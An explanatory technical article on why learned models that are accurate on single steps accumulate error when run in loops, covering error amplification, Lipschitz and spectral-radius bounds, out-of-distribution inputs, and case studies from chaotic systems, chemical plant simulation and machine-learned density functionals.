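# Compounding error when learned models are run in feedback loops

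## What it means to run a learned model in a loop

A learned model turns inputs into outputs using a rule that a computer fitted to examples, rather than one that a person wrote. Engineers and scientists use such models to forecast the weather, simulate factories, steer robots and write text. Most of these jobs require more than one output. For example, a model that predicts the state of the air six hours ahead can produce a ten-day forecast only if someone feeds each forecast back in to get the next, for forty forecasts in all. A model runs in a *loop* when its output becomes, directly or through other components, its later input.

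Models that are almost perfect on single inputs can give useless results in a loop. This is usually called compounding error, and it has two causes. The loop can amplify small errors, and it can feed the model inputs unlike its training data, on which nobody has tested its accuracy.

### Training and testing one pass at a time

Training starts from recorded pairs of inputs and their actual outputs. A training program adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, until the model's outputs are close to the recorded ones. The developers hold some pairs out of training and measure the model's error on them afterwards. A low error on these held-out pairs is good evidence that the model will do well on new inputs from the same source. The held-out test gives no information about how the model will do on inputs unlike those in the training data, which are called *out-of-distribution inputs*.

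*SkyJEPA* (2026), a work on controlling quadrotor drones, describes the common way to train a model of motion. Each training example contains the drone's state, the action it took and its state a moment later. Training minimises the average squared distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one. Every input state is one that a real drone was in, so training measures the *one-step error*, which is the error of a single pass on a true input. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it for a model of an agent's surroundings as the distance between the predicted and actual next states.

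To plan a flight, however, a controller needs the states that would follow a whole series of actions. The flight hasn't happened, so there is no recording to supply those states, and the program instead feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*, and the number of passes is the *horizon*. From the second pass onward, the input already contains the error built up so far, and the model adds new error to it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes how small mistakes in geometry, speed or the timing of a contact push the predicted path away from the data, and eventually away from anything physically possible.

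*Teacher forcing* means giving a model the true past values at every step instead of its own predictions, so that an error at one step does not carry into the next. *DreamTest* (2026), which builds learned stand-ins for the simulators that engineers use to test control software, trains its model this way on logged episodes. In use, the model has no log to follow, only a starting configuration and its own output. This mismatch is well known, but *Beyond Resolution* (2026) reports that teacher forcing remains common in models that step a climate simulation forward.

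A network's one-step error can be far smaller than its error over a rollout. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris, 2026) reports both for networks that predict how fluids and waves develop, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is roughly the score for predicting the average value everywhere. For convection, the churning of a fluid between a warm and a cold surface, the smallest network had a one-step error of 0.0139 and an average error of 5.72 over a rollout of 20 passes. When the same design was trained on a problem of sound waves, its error rose only from 0.0003 to 0.0008. A lower one-step error also did not guarantee a lower rollout error. On convection, a much larger network had almost twice the small network's one-step error, 0.0264, but its 20-pass error was 0.41, about a fourteenth of the small network's.

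### Rollouts, solvers and policies

Loops come in three kinds. One is the rollout, in which each pass represents the next moment in time, or the next word when a language model extends a text by reading what it has already written. A physical system has a true state at every moment, so one can compare each pass of the rollout with that state.

A solver repeats a calculation until the answer stops changing, and its passes do not represent steps in time. Esders, Fernandez Ramirez and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up machine learning-based chemical plant simulation*, worked with a process for making the chemical cumene, in which a distillation column sends leftover benzene back to the entrance of the plant. What leaves the first unit depends on this returning stream, which itself depends on what leaves the first unit. The solver therefore starts with a guess for the returning stream, typically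 its average in the training data, runs the guess through every unit in turn, and uses what comes back as the next guess. The value after a given number of passes is an *iterate*. A value that a pass leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*, and for a plant in steady operation the right fixed point is the answer.

Early iterates can be far off as long as the sequence converges to the correct solution, but the unit models still have to process them. Esders and colleagues trained their unit models only on steady states, and a real feed combined with a guessed returning stream usually doesn't match any steady state. The models can therefore receive out-of-distribution inputs on the first pass, before any error has had time to grow.

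In the third kind of loop, the model is a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. The agent might be a robot, a car or a game-playing program, and the horizon is the number of steps in its task. The policy's output affects its next input only by changing the agent's surroundings, which supply the next observation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, examined policies that copy an expert's recorded actions. They point out that such a policy breaks the assumption behind the held-out test because its outputs affect its later inputs. After one mistake, it may encounter observations completely different from those in the expert's record.

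Those observations are accurate. A camera on a car that has drifted towards the kerb shows the scene correctly, but the training data contain no example of how to respond because a careful human driver never drifted there. In a rollout, by contrast, the input itself is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a quantity x shrinks by 5 per cent at every step, so the true rule is x → 0.95x. Suppose also that a model fitted to data recorded while x is within 0.05 of zero learns the rule x → 1.05x. The two rules differ by 0.1x, so the model's predictions on the data are never off by more than 0.005. If the data are spread evenly over that range, the model's R² is about 0.99. R² is a standard score that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always answering with the average, and negative for worse ones.

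Now let each rule run on its own output, starting from 0.05.

| Passes | True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0525 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 6.6 |

After 100 passes, the learned value is more than a hundred times larger than anything in the data. The one-step test could not have predicted this, because it measures how far each output is from the truth, while whether values grow or shrink in the loop depends on whether the multiplier is above or below one. Like the true rule, the learned rule has a fixed point at zero, but it moves every other starting value away from zero.

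Both causes of compounding error are at work here, but starting from a smaller value separates them. From 0.01, the learned rule stays within the range of the data for 32 passes, so amplification alone causes the error up to that point. By then the rule gives 0.048, about 25 times the true value of 0.0019. Once x passes 0.05, the data don't constrain the model at all. The example assumes that the learned rule continues as a straight line, but a neural network fitted to the same data could do almost anything beyond 0.05.

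The same failure occurs with errors much smaller than turning 5 per cent decay into 5 per cent growth. With a true multiplier of 0.999 and a learned one of 1.001, R² rises to 0.999996, but the learned value still reaches 6.6, after about 4,900 passes instead of 100. A better model stays useful for more passes, but its predictions still eventually diverge if the learned multiplier is above one and the true one is below it.

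Esders and colleagues found a similarly large gap between parts and whole in the simulated cumene plant. Each of their 14 unit models had an R² of at least 0.998, but the model formed by joining them had an R² of −0.806.

### Losing the path, settling wrongly, running away

A model run in a loop can lose the true trajectory, the sequence of states that the real system passes through. The rollout still produces believable states, but they no longer match the real ones. No model can avoid this for chaotic systems, in which two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different ones because the gap between them grows exponentially. The standard example is the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that give a simplified account of convection in the atmosphere. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) uses it to explain the Lyapunov time, the time in which a small gap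 grows by a factor of about 2.7. For the Lorenz system, that is roughly 1.1 of its time units. Because the growth is exponential, an error that starts ten times smaller takes only 2.3 more Lyapunov times to reach the same size.

Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, trained a network on 100 Lorenz trajectories, then ran it on its own output from 1,000 new starting points. The average error grew roughly exponentially and began to level off after about nine Lyapunov times. After about eighteen, it matched the average distance between runs with unrelated starts, so knowing the starting point no longer helped. The 1,000 predicted states were still distributed almost exactly like the true ones.

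Whether that counts as failure depends on what the model is for. Researchers in this field call a system's state at a given moment its "weather" and the long-run statistics of its states its "climate". The network had stopped predicting the weather accurately but still reproduced the climate. For chaotic systems, *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) therefore evaluates rollouts by their statistics and does not require them to match the truth point by point beyond the Lyapunov time.

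A learned model can also settle on a wrong fixed point, an error that chaos does not excuse. This happens in the worked example if the learned rule is changed slightly to x → 0.95x + 0.004. The multiplier is exactly right, and the one-step error is 0.004 everywhere, less than the earlier maximum. Yet every starting point now leads to 0.08, which is outside the data, instead of the correct value of zero. A solver with this fault converges smoothly, so its progress gives no sign of the mistake. In the cumene plant, some solver runs did not converge, and others converged to a point that was not the plant's steady state.

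A model in a rollout can also fall into a false repeating cycle. In *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017) trained two networks on the same kind of Lorenz data, with true states as input, and then fed each network its own output. The networks differed only in the overall strength of their internal connections. Both forecast correctly at first and then lost the true trajectory, as expected for a chaotic system. The first network kept moving irregularly, as the Lorenz system does, but the second settled into a regular orbit in which one of the three variables peaked at about 30 every time. Nearby runs of the real system separate at a rate of 0.91 per time unit. The measured rate was 0.90 for the first network and 0.01 for the second, so the second was no longer chaotic.

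Both networks would have passed a check of their short-term forecasts. A somewhat longer run isn't always enough either, because *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (2018) describes rollouts that stay close to the correct climate for a while before departing from it. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) explains that chaos sets an unavoidable limit on how long a forecast can last, whereas a wrong climate comes from artificial instabilities in the learned model. A better model can in principle remove these instabilities.

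The last failure, growth without bound, is the easiest to spot. The 1.05 rule is one example. Esders and colleagues illustrate it for a solver with a curve on which one initial guess leads to the correct kind of resting point and another runs off to infinity. Real systems usually have something that keeps their quantities finite, such as friction or a limited supply of energy, but a rule fitted to their data may not include it.

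The same learned model can behave well from some starting points and badly from others. Louw and Ortega found false fixed points and cycles in some of their own networks, and they cite earlier reports of runs that diverged without bound. In their well-trained network, runs stayed among the system's usual states if they were first given enough true data to bring them there, but this was not assured for runs that started elsewhere.

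## How an error grows from one pass to the next

On every pass, a model in a loop makes a new error and carries forward the error already in its input. The sizes of these two contributions determine whether a rollout stays near the truth, settles on a wrong value or diverges.

### New errors and inherited errors

Suppose the true state is x but the loop holds x + e, so that e is the error so far. The true rule G would produce G(x) next. The learned rule f receives the wrong input and produces f(x + e). Adding and subtracting f(x), the learned rule's output for the true state, splits the new error into two parts:

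f(x + e) − G(x) = [f(x) − G(x)] + [f(x + e) − f(x)]

The first bracket is the one-step error, which a held-out test measures. The second is the inherited error, the amount by which the model's output changes because its input was wrong. When e is small, the inherited error is close to J × e, where J is the model's *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives that says how each output changes when each input changes slightly. This gives a rule for one pass:

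new error ≈ one-step error + J × old error

For a model with one input and one output, J is the slope. In the earlier example, where the true rule was x → 0.95x and the learned rule was x → 1.05x, J is 1.05. Starting from 0.05, the first pass gives an error of 0.005. On the second pass, the true state is 0.0475, so the one-step error is 0.00475, and the inherited error is 1.05 × 0.005 = 0.00525. They add up to 0.01, the gap between the learned value of 0.0551 and the true value of 0.0451.

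Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, derive the same rule for networks that step physical equations forward in time. The split into two brackets is exact, but replacing the second bracket with J × e is an approximation. The omitted terms grow with the square of the error, so the rule works best early in a rollout, while the error is still small.

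Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the error after many passes is the sum of all the one-step errors so far, each multiplied by the Jacobians of every later pass. By the end of a ten-pass rollout, the error from the third pass has been multiplied by seven Jacobians. *Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a work on predicting how objects move under different strengths of gravity, concludes that two one-step errors of the same size can have very different effects in the end, and that training on single steps does not favor the less harmful one.

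### A limit on the total

The *amplification factor* is how many times larger an existing error is after one pass, and it can vary with the input. Its worst case is the *Lipschitz constant* L, the smallest number such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs.

If the one-step error never exceeds ε, the total error is at most ε after one pass, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After k passes, the sum is

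ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply kε if L is exactly 1. The table shows this bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Passes | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

The error bound levels off if L is below one, grows in proportion to the number of passes if L equals one, and grows exponentially if L is above one. In the exponential case, a more accurate model delays the growth only briefly, as in a chaotic system. With L = 1.1, halving the one-step error means the bound reaches any given level about seven passes later.

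Asadi, Misra and Littman proved that this bound also holds for models with random outcomes in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version of it as the standard account of compounding error. For linear models without randomness, the bound is tight, meaning no smaller bound holds in every case.

Their proof also works with the Lipschitz constant of the true system in place of the model's, but ε must then be the largest one-step error on the states that the model itself produces. With the model's constant, ε is the largest one-step error on true states, the kind that a held-out test samples.

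In the worked example, the true rule has a constant of 0.95, so a model whose one-step error was at most 0.005 everywhere would stay within 0.005/0.05 = 0.1 of the truth. The learned rule ended up 6.6 away after 100 passes because its one-step error is 0.1x, which rises as x leaves the range of the data. The version of the bound that uses the learned rule's own constant, 1.05, requires only the 0.005 from the test, but it allows an error of up to 13. When the true system damps disturbances, a rollout's error can grow without limit only if the model's one-step error keeps rising on its own outputs, as it often does once those outputs stop resembling the training data.

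### Where a contraction settles

Only the end point of a solver's passes matters. The favourable case is a *contraction*, a map whose Lipschitz constant L is below one. Each pass brings any two inputs closer together, so the map has only one fixed point, and repeated passes converge to it from every start. An initial error shrinks a thousandfold within 10 passes if L = 0.5, and within 135 if L = 0.95.

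The fixed point of a learned contraction is usually a little off. To see how far, let d be its distance from the right fixed point, and let ε be the model's one-step error when the input is the right fixed point. One pass leaves the learned fixed point in place and moves the right one by at most ε. The same pass must bring the two points to within Ld of each other. The original distance d is therefore at most Ld + ε, which rearranges to

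d ≤ ε/(1 − L)

The rule x → 0.95x + 0.004 settled at 0.08 instead of zero, which is exactly this limit, since 0.004/0.05 = 0.08. With L = 0.5, the same one-step error would have moved the fixed point by at most 0.008.

This formula depends only on the error at the right answer. Errors elsewhere have no lasting effect, provided that the model contracts wherever the iterates go. A held-out test cannot confirm that it does, because the test measures errors in the model's output, while contraction depends on the model's slope. For example, a ripple with an amplitude of 0.001 that repeats every 0.00126 units of input changes the output by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 5, which is enough to turn a contraction into a map that amplifies errors.

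### Chains of models

When a loop consists of several models, an error goes through all of them before it returns to the start. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole loop is the product of the Jacobians of its parts. If one part halves errors and the next triples them, the loop multiplies errors by 1.5 on every pass. If the rest of the loop instead cuts errors to a quarter, each pass multiplies them by 0.75, so they shrink even though one part triples them.

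Errors that arise inside the chain can also grow before they leave it. Suppose the two parts with factors 0.5 and 3 each make an error of 0.01. The second part can triple the first part's error to 0.03 and add 0.01 of its own, so each pass of the loop can add 0.04. Each pass can also multiply the error already present by 1.5, so the bound on the total error after 10 passes is 4.5.

For models with many inputs and outputs, multiplying the parts' Lipschitz constants gives only an upper limit on how much the loop can multiply an error. Asadi and colleagues call this result the composition lemma. For example, one part might triple errors in temperature and halve errors in pressure, and the next might do the opposite. Each part has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the limit for the loop is 9, but the loop multiplies both kinds of error by 1.5.

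Two parts of a model that influence each other can amplify errors even if neither does so alone. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) examines models that predict a network of agents, tools and tasks, including the links between them. A wrong link disturbs the next prediction for the agents, and a wrong prediction for an agent disturbs the next set of links. Suppose each kind of error would by itself shrink to 0.8 of its size in one pass, but each also adds 0.3 of its size to the other. Two equal errors then become 1.1 times as large on every pass. Song and Cai prove that whenever errors flow in both directions, the growth factor for the coupled system is larger than the factor for either part alone.

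### Why measured errors can be far below the bound

The bound describes the worst case on every pass, so errors in real rollouts may stay far below it. For networks with fixed links, Song and Cai estimated an amplification factor from the pattern of links and the largest stretch that each layer of the model could produce. With 50 nodes all linked to one another, the estimate was 224.9, which would multiply an error by about 10⁷⁵ over 32 passes. But none of the three runs diverged, and the median squared error after 32 passes was 0.00017. On networks where a few nodes have most of the links, the estimate was only 24.3, but all three runs diverged. Larger estimates tended to go with faster error growth, but they did not reliably predict which models would diverge.

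One reason for such gaps is that the input that amplifies error most may never occur. Another is that errors can cancel. If L is 1 and each pass adds an error of 0.01, up or down at random, the typical total after 50 passes is about 0.07. The total reaches the bound of 0.5 only if every error has the same sign. A model with a consistent bias therefore does much worse in a loop than an equally accurate one whose errors vary in sign.

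Errors also do not always grow steadily. Liu and colleagues compared two models that predict how a square moves inside a box, under gravity strengths outside the training range. When both models received true inputs, the difference between their errors stayed below 0.06. In rollouts, the difference rose to about 0.38 near the twentieth pass and then shrank. A constant amplification factor above one would have made it grow without end. But the error in the square's position cannot exceed the size of the box while the predictions stay inside it.

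### Shrinking in the long run but growing first

The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a single pass can multiply an error. The *spectral radius* is more useful when the same linear step is repeated many times. A Jacobian usually has directions, called eigenvectors, in which it only stretches or shrinks an error, and the multiplier for each direction is its eigenvalue. Some eigenvalues also describe rotation. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among all the eigenvalues.

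*A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) states that every existing error eventually shrinks to zero if the spectral radius is below one, and almost every error grows without limit if it is above one. The paper counts both cases as failures for long rollouts, because with a radius below one the prediction converges to a fixed point while the real system may keep moving. In a solver, however, the user wants the output to converge to a fixed point.

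"Eventually" can be a long time. Take a step that changes two errors as follows:

| | New value |
|---|---|
| First error | 0.9 × first + 2 × second |
| Second error | 0.9 × second |

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so all errors eventually shrink toward zero. But if the first error starts at 0 and the second at 1, the first error is 2 after one pass, 6.6 after five and 7.7 after ten. It falls to 0.57 only by the fiftieth pass. This growth is temporary in a linear calculation, but in a loop with a real network, an error nearly eight times the original may push the input outside the training data, where the calculation no longer applies.

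New errors make matters worse. If every pass adds 0.01 to the second error, the first error settles at 2.0, whereas the formula ε/(1 − L) gives 0.1 if L is taken to be the spectral radius. The formula is correct only when L is the Lipschitz constant, which is 2.35 for this step, so the step is not a contraction in the ordinary sense. *Non-normal* matrices, whose eigenvectors are not at right angles, can behave this way.

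The spectral radii of a chain's parts also don't determine whether errors grow along the whole chain. Consider a step like the one above with 0.5 in place of 0.9, and a mirror-image step in which the first error feeds into the second. Repeating either step alone makes errors vanish, since both have a spectral radius of 0.5, but alternating them multiplies errors by about 4.5 every two passes. For a plant made of several learned units, the spectral radius that matters is therefore that of the whole loop. The same problem arises in a rollout, because the Jacobian usually changes from one state to the next.

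### A test on 29 networks

In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the spectral radius of a trained network predicts how fast its errors grow. They used the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case that produces chaotic waves along a line. Each state listed the wave's height at 1,024 points, and each pass advanced time by 0.001. They trained the networks on 150,000 recorded states, then ran them on their own output for up to 100,000 passes from a new starting state.

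Two of the 29 models were direct-step models, which output the next state. The other 27 output a rate of change, which a numerical integrator used to update the current state. The simplest integrator, Euler's method, multiplies the rate by the time step and adds the result to the state. The researchers also used two integrators that call the network several times per step, and an implicit version of Euler's method that uses the rate at the end of the step instead of the start. Some models were fully connected networks, and others were Fourier neural operators, which process a pattern partly as a sum of waves.

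Whether the network predicts a rate or the next state directly might matter because it affects the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. When the network predicts a rate, an error in the current state carries over to the next, changed only by the time step multiplied by the error's effect on the rate. With a time step of 0.001, this change is tiny unless the network is extremely sensitive, so the eigenvalues all lie near one. A model that predicts the next state directly has nothing in its design that keeps its eigenvalues near one.

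Ainslie and colleagues computed each Jacobian at the initial state, before any rollout. To compare models with different time steps, they divided the logarithm of the spectral radius by the time step, which gives a growth rate per unit of time. The table shows six of the models. An error of about 1 means the prediction is no better than an unrelated state. The penalty in the last two rows is a training term that discourages amplification.

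| Network | Method | Spectral radius | Growth rate | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Direct | 1.0493 | 48.1 | 0.59 |
| Fourier | Direct | 1.0620 | 60.2 | 0.034 |
| Fully connected | Euler | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 0.0013 |
| Fourier | Euler | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 0.00011 |
| Fully connected | Euler with penalty | 1.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00039 |
| Fourier | Euler with penalty | 1.00021 | 0.21 | 0.000018 |

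None of the 27 models with an integrator had a growth rate above 0.34. Two nearby true states of the equation separate at a rate on the order of 0.1, so the direct-step models amplified errors roughly 500 times too fast. The fully connected direct-step model's predictions became useless within a few tens of steps, and the Fourier model's within a few hundred. The two Euler models without the penalty were far more accurate over most of the first 10,000 steps, although the fully connected one was also useless by step 10,000. Its spectral radius was close to one, but its one-step errors were larger and kept adding up.

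In the models with an integrator, the error after p steps was about p times the error after one, which matches the bound for L = 1. This relationship held closely at 11 steps and more loosely at 101, but no longer held by 1,001. Ainslie and colleagues expected it to fail over long runs because their derivation covers only short periods.

They then used the formula ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) as a prediction instead of an upper bound, with the measured one-step error for ε and the spectral radius for L. After 10 steps, it matched the measured errors of all 24 models with non-implicit integrators. As they point out, this match hardly tests amplification. With a spectral radius of 1.0002, the formula gives 10.009 times the one-step error, almost the same as adding ten equal errors.

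The spectral radius only partly explains the errors in the table. For the fully connected networks, the formula predicts a 10-step error of 12.5 times the one-step error for the direct model and 10 times for the Euler model. The measured 10-step errors differ between the two models by a factor of about 460. Most of that gap must come from larger one-step errors in the direct model, or from temporary growth that the spectral radius does not capture. Ainslie and colleagues show that a short time step makes the Jacobian of a model with an integrator almost normal, which rules out large temporary growth. They have no such guarantee for the direct models.

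A radius near one doesn't prove that a model is good either. With a time step of 0.001, almost any network that outputs a rate of change will have a radius near one, even if it has learned the wrong physics. Ainslie and colleagues therefore compared their models' radii with 1.00025, the value they calculated from the linear part of the equation. The two Euler models without the penalty came close to this value.

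Their most important caveat is that the learned models are stable partly because they are inaccurate for the shortest waves. The true equation damps these waves so strongly that Euler's method, applied to the exact equation at this resolution, would be unstable by a factor of about a thousand. The learned models are too smooth to reproduce this damping, which helps them avoid the instability.

### Training against amplification

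The researchers tried to reduce amplification directly by adding a penalty to the training loss. Ordinary training minimises only the one-step error. The penalty multiplies this error by the Jacobian to estimate how large it will be after one more pass, and training minimises the two together.

In the Fourier networks, the new training slowed error growth for all three non-implicit integrators. Ainslie and colleagues described the error over the first 100 steps as growing with the number of steps raised to a power. That power fell from 0.956 to 0.916 with Euler's method, and from 0.998 to 0.965 and from 0.946 to 0.927 with the other two. These small reductions amount to 8 to 17 per cent less growth over 100 steps. The error after 10 steps fell much more, by a factor of four to nine. Amplification contributes almost nothing over 10 steps in these models, so most of the improvement came from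 smaller one-step errors.

The penalty barely changed the spectral radius of the Fourier networks, but it lowered that of the fully connected networks. With Euler's method, the radius fell from 1.00018 to 1.00001, further from the 1.00025 that the equation suggests. A smaller radius can thus mean that a model damps differences that the real system would amplify. Several of the fully connected networks trained with the penalty still became unstable over the longest rollouts.

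All these results come from one equation in one dimension, and Ainslie and colleagues list tests on larger systems as future work. They also measured the Jacobian only at starting states, although its values varied little across 100 of them.

### Separating the model's growth from the system's

In a chaotic system, a spectral radius above one is often correct, because nearby states also move apart in the real system. One of the implicit models, with a time step of 0.1, had a radius of 1.0189 but stayed stable for the whole run. Its growth rate of 0.187 was about right for the equation.

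Bangera and Gupta measured how much of the error growth comes from the model. They recorded a network's one-step errors along a true trajectory, then calculated how large the total error would be after one Lyapunov time if those errors grew according to the true equation's Jacobian. They divided the network's actual error at that time by this total. The ratio is about 1 if the network amplifies errors as the real system does, and higher if it amplifies them too much.

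One small network for a variant of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation had almost the same actual and calculated errors. Another for the same equation had a calculated error of 0.13 but an actual error of 0.84, so the network's own amplification had made its error more than six times larger. Across 21 combinations of equation, design and size, the ratio of actual to calculated error ranged from 0.48 to 40.

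All of these networks added their output to the current state, much as Euler's method does, so that design alone is not enough to prevent excess amplification. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the typical ratio was 0.93 for a small Fourier network, 12 for a small residual network (a design whose layers each add a correction to their input) and 33 for a small transformer, the design behind most language models. Bangera and Gupta used time steps of 0.25 for this equation, 250 times longer than in most of the models that Ainslie and colleagues tested, so the Jacobians could differ much more from the identity, the matrix that leaves every error unchanged. Shorter steps limit the amplification per pass but require more passes, each of which adds its own error.

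One of the networks for this equation had a one-step error of 0.4 per cent, but its forecasts were useless within four steps. Chaos would have enlarged an existing error by only about 7 per cent in that time.

The ratio also indicated which networks would benefit from further training to match the true Jacobian. This training cut the error by more than 10 per cent in all 20 networks with a ratio of at least 4, but in only 1 of the 34 with a ratio of 1.25 or less. In the small networks of the second group, it multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, because it raised the one-step error and these networks had no excess amplification to remove.

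## Why a loop produces inputs unlike the training data

How much a model amplifies errors in its input depends on its derivatives, but ordinary training only compares its outputs with the recorded ones. If the data vary in every direction, this usually determines the derivatives roughly, because neighbouring examples show how the output should change. But the derivative can be almost anything in a direction where the data never vary, and a loop can easily push the model's input in that direction.

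### Two quantities that are always equal

Suppose a system has two quantities, x1 and x2, that are equal in every recorded state, and each step reduces both to 0.9 times their value. Training might produce this rule:

x1 → 2x1 − 1.1x2

x2 → 2x2 − 1.1x1

When x1 and x2 are equal, both outputs are 0.9 times the input, so the rule fits the data perfectly. When they differ, each pass multiplies the gap between them by 3.1, as subtracting the second line from the first shows. The table starts from an average of 1 and a gap of one millionth.

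| Passes | Gap | x1 | x2 | Correct value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.00009 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 8 | 0.0085 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.430 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.676 | −0.111 | 0.282 |
| 16 | 73 | 36.6 | −36.2 | 0.185 |

Many other rules fit the data just as well. For example, we can start with the simple rule that multiplies each quantity by 0.9, then add c(x1 − x2) to the first output and subtract it from the second. This term is zero whenever x1 = x2, so c doesn't affect the fit, but each pass multiplies the gap by 0.9 + 2c. The rule above has c = 1.1. Any c between −0.95 and 0.05 would make the gap shrink, and c = −0.45 would eliminate it in one pass.

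The rule a program learns can depend on the initial values of its parameters. Suppose the program fits x1 → ax1 + bx2 and x2 → ax2 + bx1 by adjusting a and b in small steps. Because x1 = x2 in every example, a and b have the same effect on the error, so each step changes them by the same amount. Their sum reaches 0.9, but their difference, a − b, keeps its random initial value. The gap between x1 and x2 is multiplied by a − b each time the rule is applied. With a = 2 and b = −1.1, that factor is 3.1.

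Neural networks can behave in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when all the data lie on a flat surface within the input space, training a simple network does not change the weights that respond to directions perpendicular to the surface. These weights can make the network's output change sharply as the input moves off the surface. According to *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022), the network's outputs away from the data therefore depend on the initial values of these weights. Adding noise to the training inputs can limit the effect of these weights if there are enough data, but it can also make the network less accurate.

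### How the input leaves the data

Data from a working system often vary in far fewer directions than the input has variables. In a chemical unit in steady operation, for example, conservation of mass ties together the flows in and out. An expert's skill similarly ties a robot's or car's actions to its situation, since a good driver always steers to suit the bend in the road.

The problem also arises when the ties are only approximate. If x1 and x2 ranged from 0 to 1 in the data and differed by up to 0.001, and the real system shrinks the gap to 0.9 of its size, the rule above would be wrong by at most about 0.001. That error would hardly affect a test score, but the rule would still multiply the gap by 3.1 on each pass.

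A solver can violate the relationships between inputs on its first pass, as in the cumene plant, where the guessed returning stream need not be consistent with the real feed. In a rollout, the model's own errors violate these relationships. Its errors in x1 and x2 are rarely identical, so even a balanced input soon leads to a gap between the two.

An error moves the next input away from the training data, where the model's one-step error is larger, and that larger error moves the following input further away. Suppose the real system shrinks every existing error to 0.9 of its size, but the model's one-step error rises by 0.2 for each unit of distance from the data. An error that points away from the data then grows by a factor of up to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per pass. In the example with x1 and x2, the one-step error in the gap is 2.2 times the gap, so the factor is 0.9 + 2.2 = 3.1, as before.

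A held-out test gives identical scores to the rule that removes the gap in one pass and the rule that triples it, because x1 = x2 in the held-out examples too. A million more such examples would not change this. To distinguish the rules, a test has to include inputs where x1 and x2 differ, or run the model in the loop.

### Accurate energies with unusable derivatives

An early and clear case comes from density functional theory, the standard way to calculate the properties of molecules. The electron density gives the expected number of electrons around each point in space, and a molecule in its lowest-energy state has the density that minimises the total energy. A *functional* is a rule that turns a whole curve, such as a density, into one number. Nobody has an exact, practical functional for the electrons' kinetic energy, so most programs calculate a separate wave for each electron, which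 is slow for large molecules.

Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning*, trained a model to predict this energy in a simplified problem. They placed one to four non-interacting particles in a one-dimensional box, under a potential with three dips of random depth, width and position, and described each density by its values at 500 points. For one particle and 100 training densities, the model's mean error on 1,000 new densities was 0.15 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), compared with an average energy of 3,390. Chemists generally regard an error below 1 kcal/mol as accurate enough. A standard formula based on the density at each point was off by 217 kcal/mol.

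To find an unknown density, a program has to run the functional in a loop. It starts with a guess, calculates how the energy would change if the density rose slightly at each point, moves the density a little in the direction that lowers the energy, and repeats. The derivative used in each step has 500 components, but the three dips have only nine adjustable numbers between them, so the training densities vary in at most nine directions around any one density. The learned derivative swung wildly around the correct one, and adding more training densities of the same kind did not help.

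Li, Snyder and colleagues (2014) explain why the result was so bad in *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals*. Each direction missing from the data adds its own error to the derivative, and hundreds of these errors add up, so an ordinary search quickly leaves the region where the model is accurate. They also found that very different settings of the model gave similar test errors, so they could not have used test error to pick a setting with good derivatives.

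Snyder and colleagues repaired the loop by restricting its steps. At each pass, their program found the 30 training densities closest to the current one and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those densities varied most. It then kept only the part of the step along the five main directions, which for one particle covered 99.98 per cent of the variation. In a trial on 100 densities, the mean error was 4.2 kcal/mol with three directions and 0.86 with five, and with seven or more the search sometimes failed to converge.

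The repaired loop was still less accurate than the test had suggested. The mean error for one particle was 3.0 kcal/mol on the densities the loop found, twenty times the error on exact densities. For four particles, it rose from 0.08 to 0.6 kcal/mol. Bad derivatives may not account for the whole increase, since a functional's error normally grows when it is also used to find the density. The standard formula's error for particles in a flat box, for example, is then four times larger.

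More training data also reduced the error proportionally less in the loop than on exact densities. When Li and colleagues increased the number of training densities from 100 to 200, the error on exact densities fell from 0.13 to 0.03 kcal/mol, while the error on the densities found by their version of the loop fell from 1.4 to 0.67 kcal/mol.

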